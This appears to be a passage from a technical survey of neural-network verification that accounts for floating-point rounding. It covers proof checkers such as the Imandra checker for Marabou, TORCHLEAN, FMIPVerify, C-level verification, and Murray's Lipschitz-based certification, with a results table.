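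Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, combines directed rounding with a search that runs on graphics processors. It repeatedly splits the ranges of the variables and discards the parts that can't contain a violation. If a part becomes narrower than 10⁻⁶ and is still undecided, JET labels it "unknown", so a search can end without a verdict. In preliminary tests on a benchmark from the 2025 verification competition, Tsao and Talbot found unsound results from several leading verifiers.

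### Checking the proof with a separate program

A verifier is too large a program to prove entirely correct, so in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues check the proofs it produces. They use Marabou, a complete verifier that, like Reluplex, combines linear programming with case splits. If a property fails, Marabou outputs a counterexample, which a user can check by running the network. If the property holds, it outputs the tree of cases, with a list of multipliers for each leaf. The checker multiplies the leaf's linear equations by these numbers and adds the results, and the sum must contradict the bounds on the variables.

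Take Network A with t = 3 and the case in which both neurons are on. With z1 and z2 as the neurons' outputs, the equations are

x1 + x2 − z1 = 0, x1 − x2 − z2 = 0, z1 + z2 − F = 0.

The multipliers 1, 1 and 1 give 2·x1 − F = 0. Since x1 is at most 1 and a violation needs F ≥ 3, the left side is at most −1 and can't equal 0, so this case contains no violation. The multipliers don't have to be accurate. With 1, 1 and 0.999, the left side is at most −0.997, which still can't equal 0. Marabou can therefore search for the multipliers in floating point, as long as the final check is exact.

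An earlier checker for Marabou's proofs was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues wrote theirs in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. They formally proved that if the checker accepts a proof, the query has no solution. On average, their checker took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking. Its guarantee still concerns the network in real arithmetic.

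### The network that actually runs

Rounding is one of several ways a deployed network can differ from the verified one. George, Cruden and colleagues point out in *TORCHLEAN* (2026) that users usually export a trained network to another format before verifying it. The export can miss part of the program or change a convention, such as how a layer pads the edges of an image, in which case the certificate applies to a different network from the deployed one.

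The framework defines the network inside the theorem prover Lean and uses one description of it both to run the network and to check certificates. Lean can interpret that description in real numbers or in 32-bit floating point. The proofs do not cover the fast routines for graphics processors.

Other tools verify the floating-point network directly. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and Yin, 2024) adapts the mixed-integer approach. Its tool, FMIPVerify, replaces the network with an abstract version that allows for rounding errors, then verifies that version with an exact mixed-integer formulation. The paper reports much better results on floating-point networks than with MIPVerify, an established complete verifier. The answer is exact only for the abstract network, so it can slightly understate the original network's robustness. *Floating-Point Neural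 Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) works with the network as C code, which general-purpose program verifiers can analyse under floating-point rules.

Neither approach handles large networks yet. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that FMIPVerify was tested on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The C benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, but program verifiers solve few of its queries.

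### A certificate that includes the rounding error

Murray starts from a much looser bound. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin (the right class's score minus a wrong class's) can change with Euclidean distance. If the margin at an image is greater than L·ε, no change of length ε can alter the label. Because L covers the whole input space, it usually overestimates the change near any one image, and one might expect this surplus to absorb rounding errors.

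The surplus isn't always enough. Murray tested a certifier with a formal proof of correctness for real arithmetic and found false certificates on all three float32 networks tested, though only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a PGD search over ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then altered the networks' parameters to make rounding errors much larger, about a million times larger on MNIST. The same search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 7.9% of those on CIFAR-10, although test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Rounding is therefore a small risk for a network from an honest source but a larger one if an attacker can choose the weights.

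Raising L doesn't solve the problem. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the real-number network and certifies an image if, for every wrong class,

m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here m is the margin that the floating-point network computes at the image, E₁ bounds the rounding error in that margin, and E₂ bounds the rounding error in the margin at every allowed input. Subtracting E₁ from m gives a lower limit on the real margin at the image. Subtracting L·ε extends that limit to all allowed inputs, and subtracting E₂ converts it to a lower limit on the floating-point margin at those inputs.

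The method computes both error bounds layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of its input. For a sum of n products, the relative error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 in any order of addition, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this bound is about 0.0002 for a neuron in the first layer. In half precision, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the bound is about 3.5, so the error could exceed the sum, and Murray's method certifies nothing.

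These are worst-case limits. Before deployment, a user can also run the network in both single and double precision and measure how much the values differ. Murray proves that these measurements, with an allowance for double precision's own rounding, give a valid and tighter bound.

The table shows verified accuracy on full test sets. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, in two versions with 62 and 47 classes. GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors.

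| Dataset | Lipschitz, real arithmetic | Lipschitz, float32 | Lipschitz, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

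GPUPoly has the tighter bound on CIFAR-10 in real arithmetic but loses nearly all of its certificates once it accounts for rounding, because it adds an error allowance for every product and these allowances accumulate through the layers. The setup even favoured GPUPoly, since Murray gave it a smaller set of perturbations and counted only part of its float32 rounding error.

The Lipschitz method also loses the most certificates on CIFAR-10. Rounding error grows with the length of the whole input vector, while L·ε grows only with the perturbation. The input vector is about 200 times as long as the perturbation on CIFAR-10, but about 35 times as long on the 62-class EMNIST task, where a network with the same hidden layers loses less than one percentage point. In double precision, neither method lost any certificates when rounding was taken into account.

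Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of each layer's largest stretching factor. With exact fractions, this calculation would take tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray instead does most of it in double precision and tracks the rounding error, which takes under 20 seconds. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory doesn't cover specialised hardware routines that depart from standard floating-point rules.

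Murray's networks were all trained to keep L small, so they are not verification-agnostic. The verifiers that do best on verification-agnostic networks lack this protection. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.
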